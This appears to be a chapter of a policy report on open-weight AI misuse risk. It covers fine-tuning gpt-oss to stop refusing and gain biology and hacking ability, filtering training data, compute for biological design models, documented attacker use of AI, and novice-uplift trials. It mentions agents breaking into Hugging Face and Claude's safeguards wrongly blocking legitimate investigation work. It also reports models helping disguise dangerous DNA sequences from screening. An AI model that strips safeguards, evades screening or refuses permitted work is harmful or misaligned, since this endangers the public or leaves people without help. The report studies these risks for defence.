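The team first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Afterwards it almost never refused, and it kept its general ability. For biology, they then had it practise answering several sets of questions with a web browser. In one set, the model had to find mistakes that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory instructions.

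OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

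To learn hacking, the model practised on 264 puzzles like those used in security competitions. Its score on harder puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Without hints, neither the original nor the altered model completed a simulated attack on a network. The original had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early, and had little to do with security.

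OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to the models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests, but this comparison slightly favors gpt-oss because the team had not given R1 the same harmful training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, and the company published the weights. METR (2025), an outside evaluator, reviewed the method but took no position on the release.

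The hacking result now looks outdated, because GLM-5.3 gained its hacking ability from much the same kind of practice a year later. Z.ai may have used better tasks or much more compute than OpenAI did, and its model was stronger to begin with. An attacker who repeated OpenAI's experiment today could start from GLM-5.3.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for worst-case training of this kind before every open release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on what an altered model can do. Not every developer relies on such training. In its biology tests, Reflection AI ran Beam and 12 other open models with their recommended settings and judged Beam by how much risk it added to that of the others. Beam scored highest, at 61 percent, on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert. Four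 other open models scored at least 60 percent, so Reflection AI considered Beam's added risk immaterial.

That is reasonable for a single release. But Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open models could reach a dangerous level in small steps, without any single release appearing to be the cause. A developer that always compares its model with the last one would not notice the cumulative increase.

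### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to make open weights safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after the main training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the result as progress, but adds that nobody knows how to estimate rigorously what a model might do after realistic tampering.

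Overcoming ten times as much resistance still takes few chips. Under the first section's assumptions, a server with eight H100s can train a model with 100 billion parameters on 300 million tokens in about 15 hours. The harder part for an attacker would be collecting and checking that much suitable text, which takes expertise. Filtering therefore works best against the people who know the least biology, who are also the people a helpful model would help most.

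A filter on training data has to be thorough. OpenAI cut several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data by about half, and the model then did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the cut. A filtered model can also read whatever documents its user gives it, and Wallace and colleagues note that web browsing raises biology scores substantially. Filtering is harder still for hacking, since much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. Reflection AI left malware code and collections of exploits out of Beam's data but put off most filters for other specific harms until future models.

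### Biological models need less compute

The compute premise is weakest for specialised biological models such as AlphaFold. Many of them learn from DNA or protein sequences in much the same way that a language model learns from text. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which predicts and writes DNA, is one of the largest. Its biggest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so training took

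6 × 40 × 10^9 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The table compares four biological models with Grok 4, again assuming that H100s train at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

| Model | What it learned from | Training compute (FLOP) | On 8 H100s | On 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein structures | 10^20 | 9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Evo 1 | DNA of microbes | about 10^22 | 5 weeks | 9 hours |
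| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 years | 6 weeks |
| Evo 2 | DNA from all kinds of life | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 years | 3 months |
| Grok 4 | Mostly text | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 years | 53 years |

Grok 4 took more than 200 times as much compute to train as Evo 2. A customer below the November threshold could train any of the four biological models within about three months. But Evo 2 still used about two-thirds as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so a group with one server would have to download a model of that size rather than train it.

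Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses that killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Phages do not infect people, and Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that further training may restore abilities that developers tried to withhold this way.

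Chip limits can therefore slow the development of the next large biological model, but they can do very little to prevent smaller models or changes to a published one. Controlling the data, the subject of *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), looks more promising, because a model needs detailed information about dangerous pathogens to design one. A government could control new laboratory results much more easily than sequences that have been on public servers for decades.

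A biological model is of little use to a beginner, because it produces sequences, and the user has to know what to ask for and then test the result in a laboratory. For now, such models probably help trained biologists more than untrained terrorists. A language model that operates the biological model for the user could narrow that difference.

### Who has misused AI so far

Most of the documented attackers used American models over the internet. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. In November 2025 it described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the same tool against about 30 companies and government agencies and got into a few of them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than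 40 malicious networks since early 2024, most of which had used its models to speed up familiar methods such as scams, propaganda and malware.

Open models appear less often. In November 2025, Google described malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. The malware used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to write commands for searching the victim's computer. The model ran on a public hosting service, so the hackers needed no AI chips of their own. A few months earlier, the security firm ESET had found ransomware that ran a small version of gpt-oss on a local machine, but it turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University.

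In the most worrying disclosure, Anthropic said in September 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts and reported them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Such use is far short of an attack, and Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treats the first major one as a future event. None of the attackers in these cases is known to have trained a large model.

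Reports of misuse do not show that small groups prefer hosted models, because most are written by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which see what their own customers ask. If someone runs Beam on eight rented chips, the data centre has a record of payment and electricity use but no transcript. The companies' reports would look much the same even if nine-tenths of all misuse involved downloaded models. Investigators can sometimes find such cases on a seized computer or inside a piece of malware, but nobody looks for them as systematically as the companies look for misuse of their own models.

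Some capable attackers, including a state-sponsored group, have used hosted models even though the provider could monitor them. They had good reason to in 2025, when hosted models were better and more convenient than open ones. That reason weakens as open models catch up, and each ban gives the banned user another reason to switch.

Open weights have helped defenders in at least one incident this year. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to investigate. Claude's safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open models instead, CBS News reports.

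### How much models help a novice

The biological version of the misuse argument assumes that a model can make up for a lack of training, and for work done on a computer, it often can. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use leading models from 2025, while the others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

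AI models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with models 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices evidently did not know what to ask or which answers to trust.

Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters off. For eight weeks they worked with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but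 no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list.

Of the participants with models, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference of one person. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69 percent against 55 percent) and got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

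So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group to complete them. At the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Bad advice partly explains the poor result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor lab technique was the main obstacle. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and up to 41 percent of those 29 succeeded.

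If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic, because those who found the right answer were probably also more careful in the laboratory, and this was only one of the three core tasks. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants.

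The trial's models had their filters off, so they were a reasonable approximation of an open model without safeguards. Today's open models are probably better at biology than the trial's models were. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models, so the best available estimate of how much a downloaded model helps a novice is out of date and probably too low.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
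|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Five hours of planning on paper | 17 of 20 scored zero |

In the last trial, ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. One person with K3 scored 56 points, which was most of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices. But the trial was very small, and it had no group using only the internet, so it could not measure how much either model added. The one high score is also a reason for caution, because an attack needs only one capable person.

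Earlier trials were not much more informative. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials from 2024 that found no significant benefit, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts. Two laboratory studies from 2025 had only eight and ten participants.

### Obstacles outside the computer

As Guerra explains in her interview for RAND, a biological attacker with a correct plan still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Hong and colleagues spared their participants much of this by supplying the laboratory and everything in it. A real attacker would have to order equipment and DNA without attracting attention and would have nobody to confirm that the product worked.

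Some biologists think these obstacles are easier to overcome than they sound. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, which people can learn. If they are right, security depends more on controlling materials than on the inexperience of terrorists. RAND favours several layers of defence, including screening DNA orders, detecting misuse early and tracing attacks to whoever carried them out. Screening also needs improvement. On a test of whether models can disguise a dangerous sequence from screening software, the best open model scored 46 percent, although nobody ordered any DNA to see whether a supplier would accept it.

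A hacker faces none of the physical obstacles involved in making a biological weapon. The model can write the attack, run it and try again, and the hacker needs only a rented server and a victim with old software. Small groups are therefore likely to benefit from open models in hacking well before they do in biology. Extra chips also help them more directly in hacking, because a gang that can afford 80 chips instead of eight can attack ten times as many targets at once.
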